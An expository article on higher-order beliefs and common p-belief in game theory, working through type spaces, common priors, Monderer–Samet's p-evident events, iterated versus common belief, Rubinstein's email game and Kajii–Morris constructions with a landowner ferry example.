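# Common belief and higher-order beliefs: how prior probabilities limit what players can believe about each other's beliefs

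## What are higher-order beliefs, and how does a type space describe them?

A higher-order belief is a belief about somebody else's beliefs. In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people do, a first-order belief is about the facts, such as a rival's costs or the health of a bank. A second-order belief is about what other people believe about the facts, a third-order belief is about their second-order beliefs, and so on without end. Something is common belief when everyone believes it strongly enough, everyone believes strongly enough that everyone does, and so on for every order.

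The long sequence matters because people often have to act on a guess about what others will do. For example, two landowners on opposite banks of a river must each decide, without talking to the other, whether to build a jetty for a ferry. The crossing will be profitable if both build, but a single jetty would be a waste of timber. Each owner knows whether they themselves have the money to build, and an owner without it will not build.

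Suppose that both owners, player 1 and player 2, have the money. Player 1 has to judge how likely it is that player 2 has it too. But even with the money, player 2 will hold back if unsure about player 1, so player 1 must also judge how sure player 2 is that player 1 has the money. Player 2, in turn, has to judge how sure player 1 is about player 2's confidence. Both could have the money and think it likely that the other has it, and the ferry could still fail because they lack confidence at the third or fourth level of this reasoning.

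The economist John Harsanyi thought this regress was the basic reason game theory had made so little progress with such situations. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, wrote out the sequence for two players who don't know each other's payoffs. Player 1's choice depends on what player 1 expects player 2's payoffs to be, then on what player 1 expects player 2 to expect about player 1's payoffs, and so on. With n players, each needs n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order ones. Most game theorists had avoided the problem by assuming that payoffs were common knowledge. Kajii and Morris (1995), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, recall that critics before Harsanyi could object that every conclusion in the field rested on this assumption.

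### The basic terms

A game has *complete information* when its rules and payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. It has *incomplete information* when some player lacks part of that knowledge, typically about payoffs. A *strategy* specifies an action (or a lottery over actions) for every piece of private information a player might have. A *best response* is an action that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the player believes the others will do. A *strictly dominant action* gives a player a higher payoff than any other action, whatever the other players do. For an owner without money, staying out is strictly dominant. A *Nash equilibrium* is a list of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* extends this to incomplete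 information by requiring each player's strategy to prescribe a best response for every piece of private information the player might have, given the beliefs the player would then hold.

The last definition needs some way to say what beliefs a player "then holds", and the regress seems to stand in the way.

### Types and priors

Harsanyi avoided writing the sequence down by using *types*. A type is a complete description of what one player may privately know and believe. Chance draws a type for each player at the start of the game, and each player sees only their own.

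Harsanyi's example was two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Four chance events happen before either firm moves. For each firm, one event determines its costs and finances, and another determines how much it learns about its rival. Each firm sees the outcomes of its own two events, and both firms know the joint probability distribution of all four. This turns a game of incomplete information into one of complete but *imperfect* information, which standard methods can analyze. Both firms know the rules, including the odds of every chance event, but neither has seen all the outcomes.

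Harsanyi wanted the second pair of events so that two types of the same firm could have identical costs and differ only in what they believe about the rival. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, writes that a type determines a player's "tastes and thoughts". Much of the theory of higher-order beliefs is about players whose tastes everyone judges correctly but whose beliefs others get wrong.

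A *type space* consists of a set of types for each player and, for each type, a probability distribution over the types of the other players. (Some authors add a separate "state of nature" for facts that the players' types don't determine. The ferry problem doesn't need one because the types determine everything.) A *type profile* lists one type for each player, and an *event* is a set of type profiles.

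A type space has a *common prior* when a single probability distribution P over type profiles lies behind everyone's beliefs, so that each player's beliefs follow from P by conditioning on the player's own type. The *conditional belief* of a player of type t in an event E is then

P(E | t) = P(E and t) / P(t),

which is the share of E in the total probability of the profiles where the player has type t. The formula needs P(t) to be positive.

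Harsanyi could replace the original game with the lottery version only if each player's subjective beliefs equalled these conditional probabilities. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, called games that meet this condition consistent and proved that the distribution behind them is essentially unique. No such distribution exists for inconsistent games.

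Players always know their own types when they play, so the prior needs an interpretation. Harsanyi admitted that the lottery seems to imply that players start out not knowing their types, and he called this unrealistic. He instead interpreted the prior as the probabilities assigned by an outside observer who has all the information that the players share but none of their private information. On this reading, an event with a high prior probability is one that looks nearly certain to the observer.

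A *simple event* holds exactly when each player's own type lies in a given set, so for two players it has the form E = E₁ × E₂. "Both owners have the money" is simple because each owner can check one half of it by looking in their own purse. "Exactly one owner has the money" is not simple, because neither owner can confirm or rule out any part of it alone. If player 1's type t lies outside E₁, player 1's conditional belief P(E | t) is 0, since player 1 knows that the event has failed. If t lies inside E₁, P(E | t) is the probability player 1 assigns to the other players' types lying in their sets.

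### A type space with four types

Suppose player 1 has two possible types, a (has the money) and b (lacks it), and player 2 has two possible types, c (has the money) and d (lacks it). The common prior is as follows.

| | c: player 2 has the money | d: player 2 lacks it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: player 1 has the money | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| b: player 1 lacks it | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

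Dividing each entry by its row total gives player 1's first-order beliefs, and dividing it by its column total gives player 2's. Player 1 of type a assigns probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 to c and 0.25 to d, while type b assigns 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 to c. Player 2 of type c assigns probability 0.6/0.7 = 6/7, or about 0.86, to type a, while type d assigns 0.2/0.3 = 2/3 to type a. Having money makes each owner more optimistic about the other, as one would expect if both depend on the same harvest.

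The event that both owners have the money is the simple event E = {a} × {c}. Its prior probability is 0.6, and its conditional probabilities are P(E | a) = 0.75, P(E | c) = 6/7, and P(E | b) = P(E | d) = 0.

Type a of player 1 does not know whether player 2 is of type c or type d. In its second-order beliefs, type a gives probability 0.75 to facing a player 2 who is 6/7 sure that player 1 has the money, and probability 0.25 to facing one who is only 2/3 sure. A second-order belief in the full sense is a joint distribution over the facts and the other player's first-order beliefs. The average of player 2's possible degrees of confidence, 0.75 × 6/7 + 0.25 × 2/3 = 17/21, or about 0.81, omits both their spread and their link to player 2's money, since the more confident player 2 is the one who can afford to build.

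The third order works the same way. A player 2 of type c gives probability 6/7 to player 1 holding the second-order belief just described, and 1/7 to player 1 being of type b, who considers it equally likely that player 2 is 6/7 sure or 2/3 sure. The same calculation gives the beliefs at every higher order, so the four numbers in the table determine an infinite sequence of beliefs for every type.

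These beliefs decide who builds. Suppose that a jetty earns its owner 3 if the other owner builds too and loses 7 if not, while staying out earns nothing. Building then pays when the probability that the other builds is at least 0.7. There is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium in which types a and c both build, since a gives c probability 0.75 and c gives a probability 6/7. (There is also one in which nobody builds, as usual in coordination problems.)

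If the loss rises from 7 to 12, a player needs a probability of at least 0.8 to build the jetty. Type a's probability is only 0.75, so type a stays out. Type c is still 6/7 sure that player 1 has the money, which would be enough if every player 1 with money built. But type c can work out that a player 1 with money isn't confident enough about player 2 to build. Type c therefore stays out because of its beliefs about player 1's beliefs, and the only equilibrium is the one where nobody builds.

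### From one type space to all of them

The table allows only two types for each player. It leaves out, for example, a player 1 who has money and believes with probability 0.9 that player 2 does too. A modeller could add that type, but others might still be missing. Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, describe this as the drawback of Harsanyi's method. His types describe beliefs implicitly, by reference to other types in the same space, so "all possible types" has no clear meaning and a given space may leave some out. The explicit alternative is to list each player's *belief hierarchy*, which consists of the first-order belief, the second-order belief, and so on. Hierarchies cover every case, but they were unworkable, and Harsanyi had set out to avoid them.

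Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, showed that the two descriptions are equivalent. They started with the explicit one, in which a player's first-order belief is a distribution over the facts, the second-order belief is a distribution over the facts and the others' first-order beliefs, and each later order builds on the ones before. These beliefs must be consistent across orders. For example, if we ignore the part of type a's second-order belief about player 2's confidence, the rest must match type a's first-order belief of 0.75 and 0.25, and it does. A hierarchy is *coherent* if it is consistent in this way at every order and the player also takes it for granted that the others' beliefs are consistent.

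The hard step is to show that a coherent hierarchy is itself a type in Harsanyi's sense, meaning that it amounts to one probability distribution over the facts and the other players' hierarchies. Every coherent hierarchy assigns probabilities that add up correctly over finitely many separate events, but a probability distribution must also add up over infinitely many. Mertens and Zamir closed this gap by assuming that the set of possible facts is compact, a technical condition that any finite set meets. The set of all coherent hierarchies is then a type space, called the *universal type space*. Every other type space maps into it in exactly one way that preserves beliefs, with each type going to its own hierarchy. Mertens and Zamir also proved that a game with finitely many states can approximate any game modeled this way, so using finite tables is less restrictive than it may seem.

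Later authors relaxed the compactness condition, but the construction still requires some such condition. Heifetz and Samet found coherent hierarchies, on a badly behaved set of facts, that no type could hold. They still constructed a universal space by including only the hierarchies that arise in some type space. This problem does not arise in the finite and countable type spaces used in most work on common belief.

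In one important sense, players' choices depend only on their belief hierarchies. Gossner and Veiel (2026), in *Strategic Type Spaces*, cite a 2007 theorem by Dekel and colleagues about repeatedly removing actions that are never best responses, given a type's beliefs and the actions the others still have left. Under this process, two types keep the same actions in every possible game if and only if they have the same belief hierarchy. The actions left after m rounds depend only on beliefs up to order m. In the ferry problem with the larger loss, the first round removes building for the types without money, the second removes it for type a, and only the third removes it for type c.

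The universal type space is still enormous. With just two possible facts, first-order beliefs already fill an interval, second-order beliefs are distributions over the facts and that interval, and higher orders are more complex still. Gossner and Veiel show how much of this detail is redundant once the game is fixed. They keep only the set of actions that survives each round of elimination. For any finite game, an automaton with finitely many internal states generates all the sequences of surviving sets that can occur, because the sets can only shrink and a player with finitely many actions can lose one only finitely often. In the ferry problem, each player has two actions, so the infinite hierarchy reduces to which action is eliminated, if either is, and in which round.

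### From the prior to the beliefs

A common prior restricts the possible hierarchies because a player's conditional beliefs in an event must average to the event's prior probability. In the table, player 2 assigns probability 6/7 to type a with prior probability 0.7, and 2/3 with prior probability 0.3. The average is 0.8, which is the prior probability of a. Similarly, if an event has prior probability 0.99, a player can assign it a probability below 0.9 with prior probability at most 0.1. If the player did so more often, the event's prior probability of failing would be greater than 0.01.

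That argument constrains first-order beliefs quite well but second-order beliefs very little. With two players who may each doubt the event a tenth of the time, it guarantees only a probability of 0.8 that both give the event at least 0.9. Applying the same argument again, starting from 0.8, guarantees nothing, because the remaining 0.2 of prior probability is enough to let both players doubt this all the time. A better argument might guarantee more, or there might be type spaces in which confidence really does fall this way. Oyama and Takahashi (2020), in *Generalized Belief Operator and Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, describe the object of study as the restrictions that prior beliefs impose on higher-order beliefs. The question is what players must believe about each other's beliefs in an event with high prior probability, whatever the type space.

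## What does it mean for an event to be common belief?

The strictest form of common belief is *common knowledge*, in which players are certain at every order. The philosopher David Lewis analysed it in 1969 to explain how conventions work. People follow a convention because they expect others to follow it, and Lewis required those expectations to be correct at every order. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) recounts, Lewis knew that nobody can think through an infinite list of beliefs, so he derived the list from a public fact. If everyone hears an announcement, everyone can tell that everyone heard it, and everyone draws the same conclusion from it, then the beliefs of every order follow. (Lewis later regretted the word "knowledge", because nothing in his account ensures that the conclusion is true.)

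The game theorist Robert Aumann defined common knowledge mathematically in 1976. A player knows an event if the event contains every type profile that the player considers possible. Aumann's test starts with the actual profile and adds every profile that some player considers possible there. It then adds every profile that some player would consider possible at one of those, and repeats this step until there are no more to add. An event is common knowledge if it contains all of these profiles.

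In the ferry problem, suppose both owners have the money, so the profile is (a, c). Player 1 can't rule out (a, d), player 2 can't rule out (b, c), and at (a, d) player 2 couldn't rule out (b, d). The collection therefore contains all four profiles, so the owners have no common knowledge about anyone's money. This would still be true if the other three profiles each had a probability of one in a million.

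The philosopher Harvey Lederman has argued that people never have common knowledge of anything, even of what they look at together. Suppose Alice and Bob see a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall. Neither perceives heights exactly, so Alice must allow that the mast looks 299 cm tall to Bob. If it did, Bob would have to allow that it looks 298 cm tall to Alice, and so on. After two hundred such steps the chain reaches 100 cm, so they lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than that, although each can plainly see that it is. The philosopher Immerman replied that the chain breaks if the two know that no boat has a mast between 100 and 300 cm, and that people often have knowledge of this kind. Whoever is right, a very unlikely possibility can destroy common knowledge as easily as a likely one.

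There are two obvious ways to relax common knowledge. The first, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls "almost-common" knowledge, keeps certainty but stops after a finite number of orders. Players who have it can act as if they had no shared knowledge at all. The second, common "almost-knowledge", keeps every order but requires less than certainty. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) takes this second approach.

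### Belief with probability at least p

Each player i has a threshold pᵢ, greater than 0 and at most 1. Player i *p-believes* an event E if player i's type assigns E a probability of at least pᵢ. Let Bᵢ(E) be the set of type profiles at which player i p-believes E, and let B(E) be the set at which every player does. B is called the *p-belief operator*, and it maps events to events.

Because B(E) is itself an event, we can apply B to it again. B²(E) = B(B(E)) is the event that everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes E, B³(E) is the event that everyone p-believes B²(E), and so on. E is *common p-belief* at a type profile if the profile lies in every event in the sequence B(E), B²(E), B³(E), and so on. C(E) is the set of all such profiles.

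Monderer and Samet used the same threshold for everyone. Kajii and Morris let it differ between players and found that the results still hold. Separate thresholds are useful because players with more to lose need more confidence. An owner who earns 3 from a successful ferry and loses L from a useless jetty should build if the probability that the other owner builds is at least L/(3 + L), and L may differ between the two banks.

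The proofs use only a few properties of B. If E lies inside a larger event F, then B(E) lies inside B(F), because a type that gives E enough probability gives F at least as much. B(E) is always a simple event, even if E is not, because whether player i p-believes something depends only on player i's own type. If E is simple, B(E) lies inside E, because a type outside its own part of E gives E probability 0.

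The last property is that if a type p-believes every event in an infinite sequence E¹, E², E³, …, each contained in the one before, then it also p-believes their intersection. The probability that the type assigns to the intersection is the limit of the probabilities it assigns to the separate events, and a limit of numbers that are all at least p is at least p. The definition says "at least p" rather than "more than p" because numbers that are all more than p can have p as their limit, and the property would then fail.

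### One event in place of an infinite list

An event F is *p-evident* if everyone p-believes it whenever it occurs (F ⊆ B(F)). Monderer and Samet proved that an event E is common p-belief at a type profile t if and only if some p-evident event F contains t and lies inside B(E).

Suppose first that there is such an F. Since F lies inside B(E), B(F) lies inside B²(E) by the first property. F is p-evident, so it lies inside B(F) and therefore inside B²(E). Repeating the step shows that F lies inside B³(E), B⁴(E), and so on. The profile t belongs to F, so it belongs to every event in the sequence, and E is common p-belief at t.

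Now suppose that E is common p-belief at t. We can take F to be C(E), which contains t and lies inside B(E) by definition. We still need to show that C(E) is p-evident. B(E) is a simple event, so B²(E) lies inside it. B²(E) is simple too, so B³(E) lies inside B²(E), and so on. This gives a decreasing sequence of events whose intersection is C(E). At any profile in C(E), everyone p-believes every event in the sequence, so by the limit property everyone p-believes the intersection. Hence C(E) ⊆ B(C(E)), which completes the proof.

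The first half of the argument also shows that every suitable F lies inside C(E), so C(E) is the largest such F. For a simple event E, this means that C(E) is the largest p-evident event inside E (Oyama 2018, *Review on Common Beliefs*).

The theorem replaces infinitely many conditions with a check on one event. To check a proposed F in a finite type space, we compute the conditional probability that each type in F assigns to F and, if F isn't contained in E, the one it assigns to E. We can also find C(E) in finitely many steps, because after the first step each application of B either removes at least one type or changes nothing, so the sequence must stop. Lewis's public announcement worked in a similar way, since one fact that everyone recognises can support beliefs of every order.

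The proof uses only the beliefs that types hold, not a prior, so the theorem is still true when those beliefs come from different priors or from none. The argument is also easy to adapt. *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* (2020) follows it closely for a version in which only a given share of the population has to hold each belief. Monderer and Samet took the condition with F as their definition, and *Common $p$-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) does the same in a setting that generalises probability.

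### Common belief between the two landowners

Let E = {a} × {c} again be the event that both owners have the money. Type a gives E probability 0.75, and type c gives it 6/7. With a threshold of 0.7 for both players, both types 0.7-believe E, so E is 0.7-evident. It is therefore common 0.7-belief whenever it occurs, and we don't need to check higher-order beliefs.

At a threshold of 0.8, type a no longer believes E strongly enough, and type b knows that E is false. B(E) is therefore empty, and E is never common 0.8-belief.

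Separate thresholds for the two players give the exact limits. E is p-evident when p₁ is at most 0.75 and p₂ is at most 6/7. Because each threshold equals L/(3 + L), the equilibrium in which both owners with money build holds as long as player 1 has no more than 9 to lose and player 2 no more than 18. A single threshold for both players would have limited both losses to 9.

The theorem puts F inside B(E) rather than E, and the difference matters when E isn't simple. For example, the event that at least one owner has the money has prior probability 0.9. Types a and c are certain of it, type d gives it probability 2/3, and type b gives it 1/2. Every type therefore believes it at a threshold of 0.5, so it is common 0.5-belief at every profile, including (b, d), where it is false because neither owner has the money. A simple event can't be common belief at a profile where it is false, because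 B(E) lies inside E when E is simple.

At a threshold of 0.8, the event that somebody has money is not common belief at (a, c), even though both owners are certain of it there. B(E) is {a} × {c}, but type a assigns a probability of only 0.75 to player 2 being of type c, so B²(E) is empty. If neither owner had looked in their own purse, each would have assigned the event its prior probability of 0.9, and it would have been common 0.9-belief.

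Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, concludes more generally that better information can reduce common belief and so can make coordination harder. An event is *weak common p-belief* if it is common p-belief given what the players know, or would be if they ignored some of their information. The purses do not reduce weak common p-belief. This weaker notion is the right one for results about disagreement and trade, and it is close to a more recent notion. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) shows that each implies the other with slightly worse parameters. Converting weak common p-belief into the new notion and back gives weak common (2p − 1)-belief.

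### Iterated belief

The phrase "everyone believes that everyone believes" is ambiguous about how the beliefs are nested. Morris compares common p-belief with *iterated p-belief*, which follows one chain of beliefs at a time. The first three orders for two players are as follows, where "believes" means "p-believes".

| Order | Iterated p-belief for player 1 | Common p-belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 believes E | both believe E |
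| 2 | 1 believes that 2 believes E | both believe that both believe E |
| 3 | 1 believes that 2 believes that 1 believes E | both believe that both believe that both believe E |

In symbols, player 1's chain is B₁(E), B₁(B₂(E)), B₁(B₂(B₁(E))), and so on. Player 2's chain is the same with the roles reversed. An event is iterated p-belief if it is iterated p-belief for both players.

Common belief and iterated belief agree up to the second order. Players are certain of their own beliefs, so the second order of common belief adds only that each player believes that the other believes E. At the third order, common belief requires player 2 to believe *jointly* that player 1 believes E and that player 1 believes that player 2 believes E. Iterated belief only requires player 2 to believe each of these separately, and someone can believe two things separately without believing both together. For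 example, before rolling a die, you would give probability 5/6 to not rolling a one and 5/6 to not rolling a two, but only 4/6 to avoiding both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry treats the two notions as equivalent, which is correct only for p = 1. Morris gives a counterexample with six equally likely states, which can be arranged as a type space with four types for player 1 and two for player 2.

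| | g | h |
|---|---|---|
| w | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| x | 1/6 | 0 |
| y | 1/6 | 0 |
| z | 0 | 1/3 |

Let E be the event that player 1 is of type w or x, and let both thresholds be 0.6. Player 2's type g believes E because it gives E probability 2/3, while type h gives it only 1/3 and doesn't. Player 1 therefore believes that player 2 believes E exactly when player 1 gives type g probability at least 0.6. Types x and y do, but type w gives g only 1/2.

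At (x, g), type x is certain of E and of facing g. Type g assigns probability 2/3 to w or x, the types that believe E, and also 2/3 to x or y, the types that believe that player 2 believes E. Longer chains of beliefs about beliefs yield the same sets, so E is iterated 0.6-belief. But common 0.6-belief requires g to believe that player 1's type is in both sets. Only x is in both, and g assigns it probability 1/3, so E is not common 0.6-belief here or anywhere else in the table.

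The gap can become almost as wide as possible. Choose any r above 1/2, and any p between r and 1, however close to 1. Morris constructs a type space in which some event is iterated p-belief with a prior probability as near to 1 as we like, and yet is never common r-belief. (For r below 1/2 this is impossible, because an event that is very likely to be iterated p-belief is then also very likely to be common r-belief.)

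In the construction, each player sees a numbered signal, and the event is that player 1's signal is not 1. Player 2 believes this unless player 2's own signal is 1. Player 1 believes that player 2 believes it unless player 1's signal is 2, and so on up the numbers. Each step rules out only one signal, and after a certain number N the next belief holds for every signal, so no more are ruled out. The signals up to N have a very small total probability, so iterated belief almost always holds. For common belief, however, the earlier exceptions remain as each new one is added. Their combined probability is always enough to create another exception, until no signals are left.

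This takes a very large type space. For p = 0.999 and r = 0.501, Morris puts the size of the construction at about 5 × 10¹³²¹³ states. The best lower bound in the paper is 9 states, so the smallest example could be far smaller. In a type space of any fixed finite size, though, iterated p-belief implies common r-belief once p is close enough to 1.

### What each notion is for

Common p-belief is the notion that matters for equilibrium. Suppose a successful ferry earns each owner 2 and a useless jetty costs 3, so an owner builds only if they think the other will build with probability at least 0.6. In Morris's small type space, let both types of player 2 have the money, but only types w and x of player 1 have it. Type h assigns these two types a probability of only 1/3, so it stays out. Type w then has too little chance of a partner and stays out as well. Only type x of player 1 might still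 build, and type g assigns x a probability of 1/3, so g stays out too. Both types of player 2 are now out, so nobody builds in equilibrium. Oyama notes that in games of this kind, the types that take part in an equilibrium without randomisation always form a p-evident event inside E, and C(E) is the largest equilibrium. Building must be worthwhile for every participating type at the same time, so a type counts as a possible partner only if it has the money and is confident enough that the other player will build.

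Iterated p-belief describes what happens when players repeatedly adjust to each other's last strategy. Suppose every type has the money, but player 1 starts by building only with types w and x. Player 2's best response is to build with type g. Player 1's best response to that is to build with types x and y, and player 2's best response is again to build with type g. At (x, g), both owners build in every round, because type g responds to only one of player 1's two sets, {w, x} or {x, y}, at a time. Morris has both players revise at once and proves that they both build in every round exactly where the two sets of types that build at the start are iterated p-belief. One interpretation is that people play many times with freshly drawn types and rarely revise their strategies. Morris concedes that this process isn't especially compelling and that it was convenient because it matches iterated belief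 exactly.

Choosing the wrong notion can reverse a prediction. If a successful ferry earns each owner 9 and a useless jetty costs 10, an owner needs a probability of success of only 10/19, or about 0.53, to build. Morris's large construction works for any r between 1/2 and this number. With such an r, the prior probability is close to 1 that it is iterated 0.999-belief that player 1 has the money, but there is still no equilibrium in which anyone builds.

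## How can a nearly certain event never be common belief?

If an event has prior probability 0.99, each player will usually consider it likely. But rare doubts can spread from one order of belief to the next until the event is never common belief, even at a threshold of one half. The best-known example involves two people who communicate by email.

### The email game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, considered two players who each choose an action, A or B. In the bad state they would both like to choose A, and in the good state they would both like to choose B. Choosing B alone is costly in either state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through the game with these numbers:

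| | Both choose A | Both choose B | One chooses each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad state (probability 0.51) | 2 each | 0 each | A earns 0, B loses 4 |
| Good state (probability 0.49) | 0 each | 2 each | A earns 0, B loses 4 |

Only player 1 learns the state. If it is good, player 1's computer emails player 2's computer, and the two computers then automatically reply to each other until an email goes missing. Each email has a small probability ε of going missing. Each player sees only how many emails their own computer has sent, so this number is their type.

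When the first email arrives, player 2 knows that the state is good. When the reply arrives, player 1 knows that player 2 knows, and each further email adds another order of knowledge. If the state were common knowledge, there would be an equilibrium in which both players choose B in the good state. When they rely on email, they both choose A no matter how many messages arrive.

If player 1 has sent no emails, they know the state is bad. Choosing A never earns less than choosing B in that state, so suppose player 1 chooses A. If player 2 has sent no emails, they have also received none. Either the state is bad, which has probability 0.51, or it is good and the first email was lost, which has probability 0.49ε. The bad state is far more likely, so player 2 chooses A, which earns them almost 2 on average, while B would lose them almost 4.

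Now take a player 1 who has sent one email and received no reply. This player knows that the state is good. Either the email went missing, with probability ε, or it arrived and the reply went missing, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The first is slightly more likely, because a reply can go missing only if the email arrived. The probability that player 2 received nothing, and so chooses A, is therefore

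z = ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε),

which is more than one half. B earns player 1 at most −4z + 2(1 − z) = 2 − 6z, which is less than −1, while A earns 0. Player 1 chooses A despite knowing that the state is good.

A player 2 who has sent one email faces the same odds. That email probably went missing, in which case player 1 has sent only one email and chooses A, so player 2 does too. The argument then applies to a player 1 who has sent two emails, and so on for every type. If one email in a thousand goes missing, the first hundred emails in the good state have a 90% chance of all arriving. If they do, the players have a hundred orders of knowledge that the state is good, but they still choose A.

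(There is another equilibrium in which both players always choose B, even in the bad state, where B costs nothing as long as both choose it. Rubinstein's result is about equilibria in which player 1 chooses A in the bad state.)

### Why the replies do harm

The players would do much better if they could commit in advance. Morris and Shin (1996) show this in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* with the older problem of two generals who communicate by messenger. Only the first general knows whether the enemy is prepared. If both generals attack an unprepared enemy, each gets 1. In any other attack, each attacker loses a large amount M. A general who holds back gets 0.

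If messengers are reliable enough, the best orders are for the first general to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared, and for the second to attack after receiving at least one message. These orders fail only if the first messenger never arrives. But if the first general hears nothing back, they think the second general more likely than not received nothing. A first general who is free to choose then holds back, and the rest of the argument follows as before.

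The generals could also agree to send one message and no replies. The first general would then always be 1 − ε sure that the message had arrived. If one messenger in a hundred goes missing, he is confident enough to attack as long as M is no more than 99. Whenever the message arrives, it is common (1 − ε)-belief that the enemy is unprepared. With replies, it is never even common ½-belief, because a general who expects a reply and doesn't get one becomes less sure that his own message arrived. The extra information from replies reduces common belief, as extra information did in the example of the landowners' purses.

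The details of the exchange matter less. In *Faulty Communication*, Morris (2002) finds that coordination still fails with more realistic timing, and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once. It can fail even if every message arrives. Morris and Shin describe generals without synchronised clocks who rely on one message that arrives either instantly or a moment later, with equal probability. Attacking alone is harmful even briefly, so the first general wants to wait a moment longer after sending the message than the second waits after receiving it, but the second wants the two waits to be equal. No pair of waiting times satisfies both, so neither general ever attacks.

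### The same beliefs without the emails

In the email game, the good state starts out slightly less likely than the bad one, so the game doesn't show that a nearly certain event can fail to be common belief. Morris and Shin instead give the bad state a small probability δ. The prior matters at only one step of the argument, where a player 2 who has received nothing must think the bad state more likely than a lost first email. This holds whenever ε is smaller than δ. For example, if δ is 0.01 and ε is 0.001, this player gives the bad state a probability of 0.91. The other steps are unchanged, so the good state is never common ½-belief even though its prior probability is 0.99.

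Kajii and Morris use a similar type space without emails. The states are the numbers 0, 1, 2, and so on, and state n has prior probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ. Player 1 can't tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on. Player 2 recognises state 0 but can't tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on. This matches the email exchange with δ = ε if the state is the total number of emails sent and the players swap roles. With ε = 0.01, the first few states are as follows.

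| State | Prior probability | Player 1's type | Player 2's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | {0, 1} | {0} |
| 1 | 0.0099 | {0, 1} | {1, 2} |
| 2 | 0.0098 | {2, 3} | {1, 2} |
| 3 | 0.0097 | {2, 3} | {3, 4} |

Let E be the event that the state is not 0. Its prior probability is 0.99, and it is a simple event because player 2 can always tell whether it has occurred. Let both thresholds be ½.

Player 1's type {0, 1} gives E a probability of 0.0099/0.0199, or about 0.4975, so it just fails to believe E. All of player 1's other types are certain of E, as are all of player 2's types except {0}. Everyone therefore believes E in states 2, 3, 4, and so on, and these states make up B(E).

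Player 2's type {1, 2} is certain of E, but player 1 believes E in state 2 and not in state 1. The type again gives state 2 a probability of 0.99/1.99, so it doesn't believe B(E). B²(E) therefore contains only states 3, 4, 5, …. For the same reason, player 1's type {2, 3} doesn't believe B²(E).

Each application of the belief operator removes one more state, so Bⁿ(E) contains the states from n + 1 upwards. Its prior probability is 0.99ⁿ⁺¹, which falls below one half at the 68th order. No state belongs to Bⁿ(E) for every n, so E is never common ½-belief. This is true even in state 1,000, where both players know that E has occurred, know that both know it, and so on for 999 orders. Requiring certainty at every order would remove the same states, so lowering the threshold from 1 to ½ makes no difference here.

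If the threshold is lowered to 0.4, type {0, 1} believes E, and the only type that doesn't is {0}, which knows that E is false. E is therefore 0.4-evident, so it is common 0.4-belief whenever it occurs, and it occurs with probability 0.99. The change happens at a threshold between 0.497 and 0.498.

The type space can be finite, but it must be large. For doubt to keep spreading at a threshold of ½, each state must be less likely than the one before. If state 0 has probability 0.01, there must be more than 100 states for the probabilities to add up to 1. Kajii and Morris note that earlier work avoided the problem by assuming a finite state space and independent information. If the players' types are independent, a player's own type reveals nothing about the others, so no type gives a player more reason for doubt than any other.

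### Unequal thresholds and more players

In the two-player example, the spread stops if either player's threshold is low enough. Suppose player 1's threshold is 0.6 and player 2's is 0.4. Type {0, 1} still fails to believe E, but a probability of 0.4975 now meets the threshold for player 2's type {1, 2}. E is then common belief at state 2 and above, and these states have a combined prior probability of 0.98.

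When players' thresholds differ, a prior that prevents common belief must be designed for those thresholds. Kajii and Morris construct one for any number of players whose thresholds p₁, p₂, … sum to 1. Chance first picks a step m = 0, 1, 2, … with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵐ, then picks player i with probability pᵢ. The state (i, m) therefore has prior probability ε(1 − ε)ᵐpᵢ. In effect, the chosen player sees the number m and everyone else sees m + 1.

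A player i who sees 0 knows the state is (i, 0). A player i who sees m + 1 can't tell whether chance picked somebody else at step m or picked player i at step m + 1. This player's information set therefore consists of (i, m + 1) and (j, m) for every other player j.

Let E be the event that the step is not 0, or equivalently that nobody sees 0. E is simple and has prior probability 1 − ε. We claim that Bⁿ(E) contains exactly the states whose step is greater than n. For n = 0, this holds if we take B⁰(E) to be E.

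Now suppose that the claim is true at order n − 1, so that every state up to step n − 1 has already gone. A player i who sees n has two possibilities to weigh:

- Chance picked somebody else at step n − 1. These states have total prior probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ) and have gone.
- Chance picked player i at step n. This state has prior probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿpᵢ and remains.

After cancelling the common factors, player i's belief in Bⁿ⁻¹(E) is

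(1 − ε)pᵢ / ((1 − ε)pᵢ + 1 − pᵢ).

If ε were 0, this would equal pᵢ. Any positive ε makes it slightly smaller, so player i doesn't believe Bⁿ⁻¹(E), and the state (i, n) drops out. The same holds for every player, so all the states in step n drop out together. In later states, everyone sees a number above n and is certain that the step is at least n, so those states remain. The claim therefore holds at order n too, and every state drops out at some order.

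With three players and ε = 0.01, the thresholds could be as follows. The beliefs in the last column are the same at every step.

| Player | Threshold | Belief when the player's turn to fail comes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4975 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2979 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1984 |

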